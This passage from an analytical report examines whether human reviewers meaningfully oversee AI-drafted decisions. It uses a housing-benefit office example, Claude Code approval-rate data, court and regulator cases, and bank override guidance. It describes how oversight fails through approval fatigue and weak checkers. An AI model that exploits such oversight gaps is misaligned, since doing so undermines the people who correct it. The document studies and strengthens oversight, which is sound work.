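By the same curve, reviewing fewer drafts would help the housing office catch more errors only if it had a reasonably good way of telling which drafts to send. Suppose the reviewer has a capacity of 25 and the day's ten wrong drafts are spread evenly through the queue. Over 100 drafts, the reviewer would catch about 56% of the errors, or between five and six. Over 50 drafts, the catch rate would rise to about 87%, but if the office chose those 50 at random, they would contain only about five of the ten errors, and the reviewer would catch about four. The reviewer would catch more errors with the shorter queue only if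 it contained at least seven of the ten.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has some data on how people handle repeated approvals. By default, Claude Code used to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this led to approval fatigue. Users approved 93% of requests in Anthropic's earlier data, according to Resilient Cyber. The figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, is 97%.

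Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But if we know the number of errors, we can use the approval rate to calculate the highest possible catch rate. If the housing reviewer approved 97% of drafts, they would reject only 15 a week. Even if all 15 were wrong, another 35 wrong drafts would get through, so the reviewer would catch at most 15 of 50 errors, or 30%.

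Hyrax, a site about software development, reports a more informative test, in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline among real people gives Turan's argument some support, but fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even early in a session, the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed the agent had a reason for them. If the housing reviewer missed errors at the testers' overall rate and still overturned 2% of correct drafts, the office would make 52 wrong decisions a week, two more than without review.

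Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It used its comparison to justify making auto mode the default on several plans, and it says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. An independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone treats 13.6% as a typical catch rate for developers.

According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but approve nearly all its individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read the plans carefully and approve the requests by reflex. Some rejections must reflect preference, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. Still, it suggests that people who seem to approve anything may pay attention when the decision is larger and comes up less often.

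### Sending the reviewer fewer cases

This is the main attraction of reviewing fewer, better-chosen cases. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study of 227 radiologists, proposes that AI read the cases in which it is confident and clinicians handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. He bases this on the finding that the combination worked best when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice from the AI made clinicians perform worse.

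The approach depends on the system reporting low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. It may not do so for the tenant with the overtime. The system has read £2,100 correctly from a clear payslip and applied a simple limit, so it could easily report high confidence and send her draft out without review.

The office could use a separate AI checker to choose the cases for review, but checkers miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether language models could detect when a medical note left out something important from the consultation. The best method, which listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, found 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of those without one. Most of the other designs did little better than chance. By contrast, the classifier in the Claude Code test caught most of the dangerous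 commands. An office needs to know how well a checker catches the errors in the office's own drafts before it lets any of them skip the reviewer.

A cruder rule might work better in housing support, with the reviewer seeing only the drafts that stop a payment. There are about ten of these a day, and they can do the most immediate harm. The reviewer could spend 45 minutes on each, enough to read the whole file and phone the tenant. Errors in the other 90 drafts would go through unless something else caught them, and under the ICO's draft guidance those tenants would be receiving solely automated decisions. The office might reasonably accept this for a draft that continues a payment unchanged, but not for one that refuses a new claim.

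### Evidence first, and shorter shifts

The heart-sound experiment gives serious reason not to assume that showing reviewers the evidence before the recommendation helps. But its participants judged the same recording twice, so forming a view first gave them no new information, and many lacked the confidence to defend their first answer.

In the housing office, having the reviewer read the payslip early could also make an automatic comparison possible. If the reviewer first entered £1,600 as the tenant's regular earnings, the screen would then show that the system had used £2,100. The reviewer would have a specific discrepancy to resolve and could use the payslip to resolve it. The office would have to test whether this helps reviewers catch a larger share of errors.

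Rotation has less evidence behind it. On Turan's assumed curve, two people reviewing 50 drafts a day each would catch about 87% of the errors they saw, while one person reviewing all 100 would catch about 56%. Both could spend the other half of the day on casework, so the office would need no extra hours. The Claude Code figures suggest a much smaller gain, since the testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. Rotation also wouldn't help a reviewer whose screen doesn't show the payslip.

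### Measuring the catch rate with seeded cases

An office can use seeded cases to estimate how many errors its reviewer misses. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound experiment, Neely (2026) recommends that any executive who relies on human oversight use such cases to measure how often reviewers catch the errors. Neely also recommends setting thresholds at which the machine must defer.

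For the housing office, five seeded drafts a week would add 1% to the queue. After ten weeks, the office would have 50 results. If the reviewer had caught 30, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That would be enough to show that the reviewer's catch rate was well above 18%, but not to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 70%.

The seeded errors must resemble real ones. If the office planted only misspelt names and impossible dates, the reviewer might catch nearly all of them and still approve every overtime mistake. Copies of past errors with the personal details changed would be a fairer test, though they would only show how well the reviewer catches the kinds of error the office already knew about. Someone must also make sure that a seeded draft can't reach the payment system if the reviewer approves it.

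Seeded errors can't show how often the reviewer rejects correct drafts. To find out, the office could ask experienced caseworkers to recheck a sample of the rejected drafts without telling them the reviewer's decision. If they agreed with only half the rejections, the reviewer's high catch rate on seeded errors would be much less reassuring.

### What a field trial would need

Laboratory studies and seeded cases can't settle the dispute between Green and people who trust a well-equipped reviewer. Nobody in the heart-sound experiment had worked with the system for a year, and no patient depended on the answer. A better test would study the usual reviewers working on real files in offices that already use an AI system.

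The researchers would save each draft before the reviewer saw it. For a random sample of cases, two experienced caseworkers would decide each one from the original documents, without seeing the draft or the reviewer's decision, and a senior colleague would settle any disagreement. The researchers would compare the draft with this answer to see whether the system was wrong, and compare the reviewer's decision with the same answer to calculate the catch rate and the rate of wrong overrides. They wouldn't have to let any unreviewed draft take effect.

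Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for success: the person and the AI system together should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than people working without it. The housing trial could test both. The two caseworkers' separate answers would give a rough estimate of how often people make mistakes without the system. The estimate would be slightly too low, because their answers also help determine which answers count as correct.

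To measure the effect of volume, the researchers would randomly assign reviewers to days with 50 drafts or 100, and record where in the day each draft came. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 60% and 80%, they would need about 81 wrong drafts at each workload, or about 1,620 files in all if one draft in ten is wrong. At 15 minutes a file, the two caseworkers would spend 810 hours between them. One small office couldn't spare that much time, but several offices that used the same software could share the work, or a regulator could pay for it.

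If reviewers caught 80% of the errors at 50 drafts a day and 60% at 100, the office could decide whether catching the extra errors was worth paying a second reviewer. If they caught few errors even at 50, with the payslip in front of them and time to read it, giving them more time would be hard to justify, and Green would have a strong case for keeping the system out of that office.

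## Whether the reviewer's authority is real, and who answers for the outcome

A housing reviewer may find the overtime on the payslip and reject the draft, but this doesn't protect the tenant if a manager reinstates the draft that afternoon. The reviewer has formal authority if the job description and the software allow a refusal. Usable authority also depends on the consequences the reviewer faces for refusing and whether the refusal stands.

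The fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019 shows the difference, although the cathedral's alarm wasn't an AI system. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the alarm alerted the monitoring office to a fire but didn't give its exact location. The employee on duty, who was alone and on his third day, sent a guard to check, and the guard climbed the wrong staircase. The employee then rang his manager instead of the fire brigade and couldn't reach him. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the brigade. The employee could have called the brigade at any point, but he had little training and nobody to support him if he was wrong.

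### How an office takes authority away

A productivity target can unintentionally weaken a reviewer's authority to reject drafts. Suppose the housing office expects each reviewer to finish 100 drafts a day and counts a rejected draft as unfinished until a caseworker has decided the case. A reviewer who correctly rejects ten of 100 drafts has finished only 90, while one who approves all 100 has met the target. The office could fix this by counting a rejection as finished work.

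Requiring paperwork only for rejections has a similar effect. The caseworker who takes over a rejected draft needs to know what was wrong with it, but a reason code and one line of explanation would usually be enough. The office could also ask reviewers to name the document that supports each approval, so that approving takes some effort too.

Managers can take away a reviewer's authority by reversing rejections. Suppose the reviewer rejects 40 of the week's 50 wrong drafts and the manager, worried about the backlog, reinstates 15 of them without opening the files. The reviewer's catch rate is still 80%, but the rejections protect only 25 of the 50 tenants at risk. The reviewer will probably start to let through the kinds of draft the manager always reinstates. Some reversals are proper, since reviewers make mistakes. But a manager who reverses a rejection has made the decision, and should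 read the file and sign for that decision.

Finally, the office may act before the reviewer has finished. For example, the payment system might cancel transfers on Thursday night when the reviewer has until Friday to check the drafts. A Friday rejection then comes too late for the tenant to pay that week's rent, even if the office calls the cancellation a "temporary hold pending review."

### What the UK regulator found in recruitment

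In March 2026 the UK regulator, the ICO, published *Recruitment rewired*, which gives evidence of how such pressures work in hiring. The report draws on voluntary discussions with employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to its *Introduction*, the ICO contacted 37 employers, met 16 of them by video and corresponded with the other 21. It looked at privacy notices, risk assessments and, in some cases, demonstrations of the software.

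Most of the employers thought their tools probably fell outside the rules on automated decisions. They called the tools "decision support" because a hiring manager looked at the candidates' scores and chose who advanced. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 employers were probably making solely automated decisions. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers faced with many applications concentrated on the high scorers. The regulator often saw signs that they were unlikely to look at lower-scoring applicants' answers or even their scores. In the chapter's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager's training says to review every score, but the manager studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as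 solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

The ICO's *Key findings* reports that the conflict between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable when employers turned people down. A successful candidate in the same process may have received a careful human decision. In one of the ICO's examples, about 10,000 people apply for 100 jobs. Spending even one minute on each of the 9,900 rejections would take 165 hours, and avoiding that work is much of the reason for buying the tool.

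The figure of 16 out of 37 doesn't show how common the problem is among all employers, because the ICO chose employers it already thought were likely to use automated tools, partly from case studies on the tool makers' websites. It studied their procedures but didn't audit them or trace what happened to particular candidates. Even so, employers who had volunteered to explain themselves to a regulator couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores.

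The housing office could have the same problem in reverse. Its reviewer might read every draft that stops a payment but approve refusals of new claims without reading them, because a refused applicant has no payment to lose. Those applicants would get no meaningful review, even though the office reviews other people's cases properly.

### How courts have tested human involvement

The Amsterdam courts had to decide whether people or software had dismissed a group of Uber drivers. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the appeal judgments, nobody from the company contacted the drivers in person or heard their side, and they lost a lot of income. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber called the closures final and ruled out reactivation.

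Uber replied that people had made the decisions. It said its software flagged possible fraud, a specialist team investigated, and two members of that team had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the district court accepted this explanation as showing meaningful human intervention.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. Uber said it had a team in Kraków that investigated by hand, but the court found that the company hadn't shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers. WageIndicator notes that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. The district court had relied on Uber's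 description of its procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference.

The legal test comes from European data protection guidelines. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on the judgments, summarises it this way: someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must intervene, and the intervention must be more than symbolic. Two people in Kraków could have had full authority on paper and still have failed that test.

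The court ruled the same day in a second Uber case and in one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The Ola drivers had asked for information about their fraud probability scores, their earning profiles and how the company allocated rides, according to WageIndicator. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists allocating rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and closing accounts among the processes that the court treated as automated decisions.

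The court ordered the companies to give the drivers most of the information they had asked for. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a further ruling in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply, which led to €584,000 in penalty payments.

The court held that the right to an explanation applies only to decisions that are solely automated, so a driver would lose that right if a person had properly reviewed the case. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human ultimately makes, and prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that wasn't fully automated. A tenant would want to know why the system read £2,100 as her monthly income even if a reviewer had signed the letter.

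The EU Court of Justice decided a related question in SCHUFA (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA maintained that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Chiodo and colleagues read this as a case in which a person seemed to have the final say but considered only the score, which made the human step easy to automate.

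In Amsterdam the problem was the company's own reviewers, but SCHUFA shows that responsibility can also move back to whoever supplied the output. If an EU housing office nearly always followed its software, a court might treat the software company as having decided the claims, though it would have to consider how closely the drafts resemble a credit score.

In the most recent decision, from August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked with it on the case, the Dutch authority found that nobody had intervened when Uber blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. It counted even the temporary blocks as significant decisions, because a blocked driver can't earn. The housing office's "temporary hold" would be hard to defend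 on that reasoning.

Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported that Uber strongly disagreed with the regulator's decision, said its policies include human reviews, and planned to appeal. A court may therefore have to decide again how far a policy counts as evidence of what people did.

Legislators can also reserve a decision for a particular kind of person. Arizona's HB 2175, for example, requires a medical director to review certain health insurance denials individually. This stops an insurer from approving a batch of denials with one signature, and it gives the decision to someone qualified to disagree. But if the insurer's targets leave the director half a minute for each denial, patients may gain little from the requirement. An inspector would have to ask, as the Amsterdam court did, for cases in which the director's review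 changed the result.

### Blame without control

When a reviewer has formal authority but can't use it, the office can still point to their signature. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that a human operator can protect the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure. As Chiodo and colleagues summarise it, the person takes on the accountability while a possibly faulty system stays in place.

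The main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. An employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when its sensors picked up a woman crossing the road, 5.6 seconds before the collision. Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise a pedestrian crossing outside a marked crossing, so for about four seconds it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. The car first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly how long a person takes to react. The employee faced all the criminal liability, although investigators had also criticised the company's safety culture.

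The employee was only partly a scapegoat. They had been looking down since six seconds before the crash, allegedly at a phone, and someone watching the road might have braked in time. But Uber had designed a job that required a person to hover over the controls without touching them, and had written software that couldn't identify the danger. The employee can reasonably answer for looking away, but not for the classification error or the late warning.

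Chiodo and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that courts should be wary of holding a reviewer solely liable, because many failures have causes the reviewer doesn't control. They make an exception for deliberate malice and serious negligence, but even then they want designers to answer for the lack of safeguards. They knew of no case in the EU or UK that had tested a reviewer's own liability.

They also accept that sharing responsibility fairly gets harder as people become more involved. If the housing system questioned the reviewer about the payslip and adjusted its draft after each answer, it might be impossible to tell later which of them had introduced a mistake. They suggest courts could borrow from an English asbestos case, *Barker v Corus* (2006), in which workers had developed cancer after exposure at several employers and nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused it.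 The House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament changed this for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the employers. That history suggests that the office can divide responsibility among its staff and supplier, but the tenant shouldn't have to collect her compensation from four different people.

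The case for naming one person is that shared blame can make everybody careless. A reviewer who knows that the manager, the system owner and the provider will share the blame risks little by approving a draft without opening the payslip. Putting the reviewer's name on the letter gives them a reason to check. The tenant also gains someone to ask, and an office that has to put a name beside each decision can't simply blame "the system". Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to justify decisions may make a reviewer more attentive.

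The lawyers who filed invented citations had signed their own names, so a signature doesn't guarantee care. Signatures may still help, since more lawyers might have been careless without them. But signing for a decision doesn't give a reviewer evidence that is missing from the screen, such as a payslip. A reviewer who expects blame for every mistake may also escalate half the queue to protect themselves, which leaves tenants waiting and moves the same decisions to somebody with even less time.

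Both arguments can be right if the office specifies what reviewers are responsible for when they put their name on a decision. Reviewers who must answer for opening the documents and deciding honestly on what they show have a reason to be careful. Making them answer for the software's accuracy as well doesn't add anything they can act on.

### Who answers for what in the housing office

To divide responsibility fairly, people should be held responsible only for what they have the information and power to act on. In the housing office, this means each party bears a different share of the responsibility.

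| | Answers for | Needs, to answer fairly |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Reading the documents, deciding each draft on what they show, and saying so when they can't judge it | The full file, enough time, and rejections that stand |
| Reviewer's manager | Workload, targets, the treatment of staff who reject drafts, and any rejection the manager reverses | Figures on workload and reversals, and the power to slow the queue or add staff |
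| System owner | What the screen shows, when payments stop, and whether the office keeps using the system | Figures on errors and rejections, and the power to change or stop the system |
| Provider | Faults in the software, warnings about known weaknesses, and a "reject" button that works | Reports from the office, and access to the software |

Suppose ten wrong decisions reach tenants in one week and the office works out why. In four cases, the payslip wouldn't load. The reviewer had reported this on Monday, and the system owner had told them to carry on using the summary. In three, the reviewer rejected the draft and the manager reinstated it without reading the file. In one, the payment stopped before the reviewer's deadline. In the remaining two, the reviewer had enough time and had the payslip open, but approved the draft anyway.

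The reviewer answers for two of the ten, the manager for three and the system owner for five. If the payslips failed to load because of a fault that the provider knew about and only the provider could repair, the provider shares responsibility for those four. The reviewer might have taken the blame for all ten under the usual arrangement of one signature on each letter.

Ignorance excuses only someone who couldn't reasonably have learned more. Otherwise, the principle would reward people for not finding out. A system owner who never asks how many drafts the reviewer rejects may not know about a fault, but answers for not asking because they had the power to ask. A reviewer who approves a draft without its payslip is also responsible if nothing prevented them from rejecting or escalating it.

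None of this reduces what the office owes the tenant. She didn't choose the software or set the targets, and she can't see which of the four people failed her. The office should restore her payment and cover any late fee before it works out who was responsible.

### Records that would show authority is used

Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it couldn't point to cases in which a human conversation had settled the outcome. An office that wants to avoid this can keep a few records from the start:

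- when the reviewer opened the draft and its documents, and when the decision took effect;
- how often the reviewer rejected or changed a draft, separately for each kind of outcome;
- how many rejections stood, and who reversed the others and why;
- how many drafts the reviewer had to finish that day; and
- whether reviewers who reject more drafts than their colleagues get worse appraisals or lose shifts.

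The figures are more informative when read together. In the earlier example, 40 rejections a week would look healthy until someone noticed that only 25 had stood. Splitting the figures by outcome would reveal the pattern that the ICO found in recruitment, where the overall record can show a busy manager making real choices even though nobody opens a red candidate's answers.

Staff can game such records. A reviewer can open each payslip for two seconds without reading it, and if the office sets a quota for rejections, reviewers will meet it whether or not the drafts are wrong. So somebody outside the reviewer's line of management should trace a few rejected drafts each month, checking what the reviewer saw, what they decided and whether the tenant's next payment arrived.

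## What repeated rejections should trigger, and who must act

Rejecting a wrong draft protects one tenant but doesn't correct the system, so the next tenant with a similar payslip is still at risk. A single rejection is little evidence of a fault in the system, because the file may have been unusual or the reviewer may have made a mistake. But if a reviewer rejects two dozen drafts in a week for the same reason, the cause is probably not chance, and somebody needs to find out what those drafts have in common.

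### A week with 60 rejections

At a catch rate of 60%, the housing reviewer rejects about 39 of the 500 drafts in a normal week, nine of them by mistake. The weekly total varies by chance. If each draft has a 7.8% chance of rejection, the standard deviation (a measure of how far weekly totals usually stray from the average) is the square root of 500 × 0.078 × 0.922, or about six. Nearly every normal week should fall within three standard deviations of the average, between 21 and 57 rejections.

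In one week, the reviewer rejects 60 drafts. The office sorts the rejections by reason and finds that 24 concern self-employed income, when the usual number is three. The other 36 are normal for a week, so something has probably changed in the self-employed drafts, rather than the reviewer becoming stricter in general.

If all 24 rejections were correct and the reviewer caught 60% of the errors, about 40 self-employed drafts were wrong and 16 of them went out. This estimate depends on the catch rate, which may differ for this kind of mistake. With a catch rate of 80%, 6 wrong decisions would have gone out, and with 40%, 36 would have. The office can use the estimate to judge how urgent the problem is, but it has to open the files to find the affected tenants.

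### What bank supervisors have asked for

American bank supervisors set out this reasoning in 2011 in SR 11-7, their guidance on the quantitative models that banks use to approve loans, value investments and measure risk. The passage also appears in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of three federal agencies that supervise American banks. That document repeats the 2011 text with small technical changes.

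The guidance defines an override as the use of expert judgement to ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. Each override indicates that the model has limitations or isn't working as intended in some respect. Banks should examine the reasons for overrides and track how they turn out. If the override rate is high, or overrides consistently improve on the model's performance, that is "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

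The housing system meets the second condition even in a normal week, because the reviewer's 39 rejections cut the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 29. By the 2011 standard, the head of payments should have asked for repairs long before the total number of rejections reached 60.

The three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), doesn't mention overrides. The agencies still value feedback from users and expect banks to consider adjusting or redeveloping a model whose performance departs meaningfully from expectations. Banks must now work out from these general principles how to treat frequent overrides.

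SR 26-2 is also not enforceable. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) rescinded the 2011 guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which confirms that supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to comply with SR 26-2. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, and banks must choose their own controls for them. If the housing system uses a language model to write its drafts, SR 26-2 wouldn't cover it even if a bank ran it. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

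International rules are firmer. The Basel Framework, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), sets standards for banks that use their own credit ratings to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must monitor when staff override a model's rating, exclude a variable or alter an input. They must name the people who approve overrides and track the performance of overridden ratings separately. Their procedures for human review must also include credible, continuing efforts to improve the model.

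If the housing office followed the Basel wording on altered inputs, it would count corrections that a tally of rejections misses. Suppose the reviewer changes a tenant's income from £2,100 to £1,600 and has the system draft the decision again. The second draft is right and the reviewer accepts it, so the office records no rejection, although the reviewer has corrected the same mistake.

### From a reason code to a threshold

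The feedback process starts with the reason code, the short label that a reviewer picks when rejecting a draft. Hospitals have asked clinicians for such reasons for years and have found that the answers can be almost useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million medication alerts that clinicians in Saudi Arabia had overridden. The clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose a generic one for 43.3%. Of the reasons they typed in themselves, 68% were nonsense.

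Even a sensible reason for overriding an alert may not help anyone repair the system. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. The most common reasons they gave were plans to repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient. Doctors who disagreed with the recommendation, or whose patients couldn't tolerate the drug, explained this in free-text comments.

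The housing office's codes should therefore name what was wrong with the draft, such as "expenses not deducted" or "one-off payment counted as regular". About a dozen codes would cover most cases, and reviewers could write a one-line comment for the rest. Someone should read those comments every month and add a code when the same explanation keeps appearing. If there are many comments, the office could try summarising them with a large language model, as *Why do users override alerts?* did.

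Next, the office groups the rejections by features that might point to a shared cause, such as the type of income, the type of document or the version of the software. If it checked only the total, it would miss a smaller problem, since rejections in self-employed cases could have risen from three to 21 without taking the week's total past 57.

A separate limit for each group would be more sensitive. The standard deviation of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of its average, so a group that averages three rejections would have an upper limit of about eight, three standard deviations above the average. Self-employed rejections were running at nearly five a day, so the ninth, the first above the limit, would have come on Tuesday. The office could then have held the remaining self-employed drafts from Wednesday and stopped about ten of the 16 wrong decisions.

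With more limits, the office will get more false alarms. If the usual 39 rejections a week were spread across 13 groups, averaging three each, at least one group would exceed eight by chance in about one week in 20. That would mean two or three wasted inquiries a year, which seems acceptable.

Real weekly totals also vary for reasons other than chance, such as a rent increase or the end of the tax year. In *Closing the Fluid Gap*, an account of a hospital project on intravenous fluids, results varied so much that ordinary limits would have risked false alarms, so the team used a chart with adjusted limits. If the housing office's past totals had a standard deviation of nine instead of six, its limits would be 12 and 66, and a week with 60 rejections wouldn't stand out. The hospital team also looked for eight results in a row on the same side of the average. The housing office could use this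 rule to notice a slow rise to 45 rejections a week, which would stay below the upper limit.

None of these limits would catch a fault that has existed since launch. The overtime mistake affects ten drafts every week. A reviewer who catches 60% of them rejects six, and those six are already part of the normal 39 rejections. The office could watch its chart for a year without an alarm while about 200 tenants received wrong decisions. So it needs another trigger for steady faults. Each month, the system owner could receive a list of the most common reason codes and have to decide what to do about the top three.

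Some errors should prompt action after one rejection. If a draft contains another tenant's bank details, the office shouldn't wait for eight more rejections. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital applied a similar idea to alerts, saying false positives were tolerable "for things that are more serious". The housing office could accept more false alarms about drafts that stop a payment than about drafts with a misspelt address.

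### The system owner and the deadline

When a group crosses its limit, the notice should go to the named system owner, who in this office is the head of payments. A shared inbox or monthly committee is a poor substitute because nobody in particular has to respond.

The 2011 bank guidance made each model's owner ultimately accountable for its use and performance. It also called for separate control staff with the authority to restrict a model. The housing office could divide these roles in the same way, because the head of payments is responsible for the queue and has a conflict of interest when restricting the system would slow it.

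The bank guidance calls the wider principle "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced SR 11-7, defines it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. SR 26-2 keeps the principle and calls for expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

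A housing reviewer may have the competence to challenge the system but usually lacks the influence. The FDIC text suggests judging influence by cases in which a bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of what the people checking it found. If the housing reviewer had reported ten patterns in two years and the office had changed nothing, the reviewer's challenge would not be effective, even if managers had received the reports politely.

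A deadline matters because a fault keeps causing harm while people discuss it. The self-employed fault leads to about 16 more wrong decisions each week. The office could give the head of payments one working day to restrict the affected drafts or explain in writing why not, and ten working days to establish the cause. If the first deadline passes without a decision, the system should automatically stop drafting self-employed cases, so that a busy or reluctant owner can't prolong the fault by doing nothing.

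### Four possible causes

The 24 rejections show where to look, but not what went wrong. Four causes could produce the same count.

| Cause | What might have happened | Test | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fault | After an update, the system treats a business's takings as the owner's income | The draft stays wrong when the system has every document and the rule is clear | The provider repairs the software; the system owner restricts it until then |
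| Missing data | The page of the accounts that lists expenses no longer reaches the system | The draft comes out right when someone adds the page | The system owner restores the page and blocks drafts that lack it |
| Unclear policy | The rules don't say whether to average income over three months or 12 | Experienced caseworkers decide the same files differently | Whoever writes the eligibility rules |
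| Inconsistent reviewers | A temporary reviewer allows more expenses than the rules permit | Caseworkers agree with each other, but reviewers disagree about the same files | The reviewers' manager |

The office should start by having two experienced caseworkers decide the 24 files separately, without seeing the drafts. At 15 minutes a file, this takes each of them six hours. If they disagree with each other on many files, the office should review the rule before testing the software, because nobody can yet say which drafts are wrong. If they agree that the reviewer was right, the office can rerun the files with complete documents to see whether the data or the model caused the errors.

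Review in this office can be inconsistent even though there is normally only one reviewer. A substitute may have covered for two days, or the usual reviewer may have changed their approach after a training session. Comparing rejections by date and reviewer would show this quickly.

Causes can also combine. If the provider's update made the system rely on a document that many self-employed tenants don't have, the office can blame the model and the provider can blame missing data. The system owner should restrict the drafts without waiting for them to agree.

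### Repair, suspension and the decisions already sent

Suppose that 80 of the week's 500 drafts concern self-employed tenants and that the cause is a fault in the software. Until the provider repairs it, caseworkers could decide all 80 by hand. At 30 minutes each, this would take 40 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. Holding only the self-employed drafts that stop, reduce or refuse a payment would take less time, but the office would have to accept the risk of overpaying some tenants for a few weeks.

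Asking the reviewer to "be extra careful with self-employed cases" would leave the fault in place and rely on someone who has just let through about 16 of 40 wrong drafts. It would take even less effort, though, and many offices would probably do it.

The office should test the repaired version before lifting the restriction. The FDIC text recommends running the original and adjusted models side by side against known outcomes, and says further changes are likely to be needed if the adjusted model doesn't do better. The office can use the 80 self-employed files for this test once caseworkers have established the right answers. It should add some ordinary payslips, in case the repair has broken something that used to work.

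The office must also recheck decisions it has already sent. Of the 80 self-employed drafts, the reviewer rejected 24 and approved 56. Rechecking those 56 takes 14 hours at 15 minutes each, and should find the 16 wrong ones. The caseworkers should start with stopped payments, since those tenants may already be behind on rent. They should also check earlier weeks, back to the date of the update or the last week in which rejections of self-employed drafts were at their normal level. If the office stopped a payment by mistake, it restores the payment without waiting for an appeal.

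Finally, the system owner reports back to the reviewer. In a short message, the owner could confirm that the reviewer was right in 23 of the 24 cases, identify the one that was wrong and explain why. The owner could add that the software was counting takings as income and that the system won't draft these cases until the provider has repaired it. The reviewer learns from the mistake and has an incentive to keep choosing reason codes carefully. People who never hear what happened to their reports tend to put less work into them, which makes the next fault harder to find.

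### When rejections fall

If there are fewer than 21 rejections in a week, the provider may have improved the software, an automated check may now be removing obvious errors before they reach the queue, or the reviewer may have stopped reading.

Suppose total rejections fall to 15. If the reviewer works as before, only about nine drafts were wrong, and three or four of them got through. If there were still 50 wrong drafts, the reviewer caught six, or 12%, and 44 got through. The office would see the same 15 rejections in both cases.

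Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs that would help tell these apart. Reviewers may spend less time on each case while approving as many as before, or they may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Declining disagreement with an AI agent is another possible sign that its overseer is giving in, though a manager might assume that the agent has improved. The housing office could check how often the reviewer opened a payslip that week. It could also plant 20 cases with known errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors should find about 12 of them, while one who catches 12% should find only two or three.

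Rejections may instead have fallen because the reviewer was on holiday and a colleague worked through the queue, or because the software began to record rejections as edits. The head of payments should find out why they fell before telling the trustees that the system has improved.

### What hospitals have learned from overridden alerts

Hospitals have more experience than most organisations in using rejections to find faults. Their software interrupts clinicians with warnings about problems such as drug interactions. Clinicians can dismiss a warning and carry on, which hospitals call an override.

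One fault can account for a large share of the overrides. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One combination of two kinds of blood-thinning drug produced 49.8% of all alerts. The software checked for interacting prescriptions over too long a period and did not account for patient details such as heart measurements. The hospital could remove up to half of the alerts by correcting how its software handled that combination.

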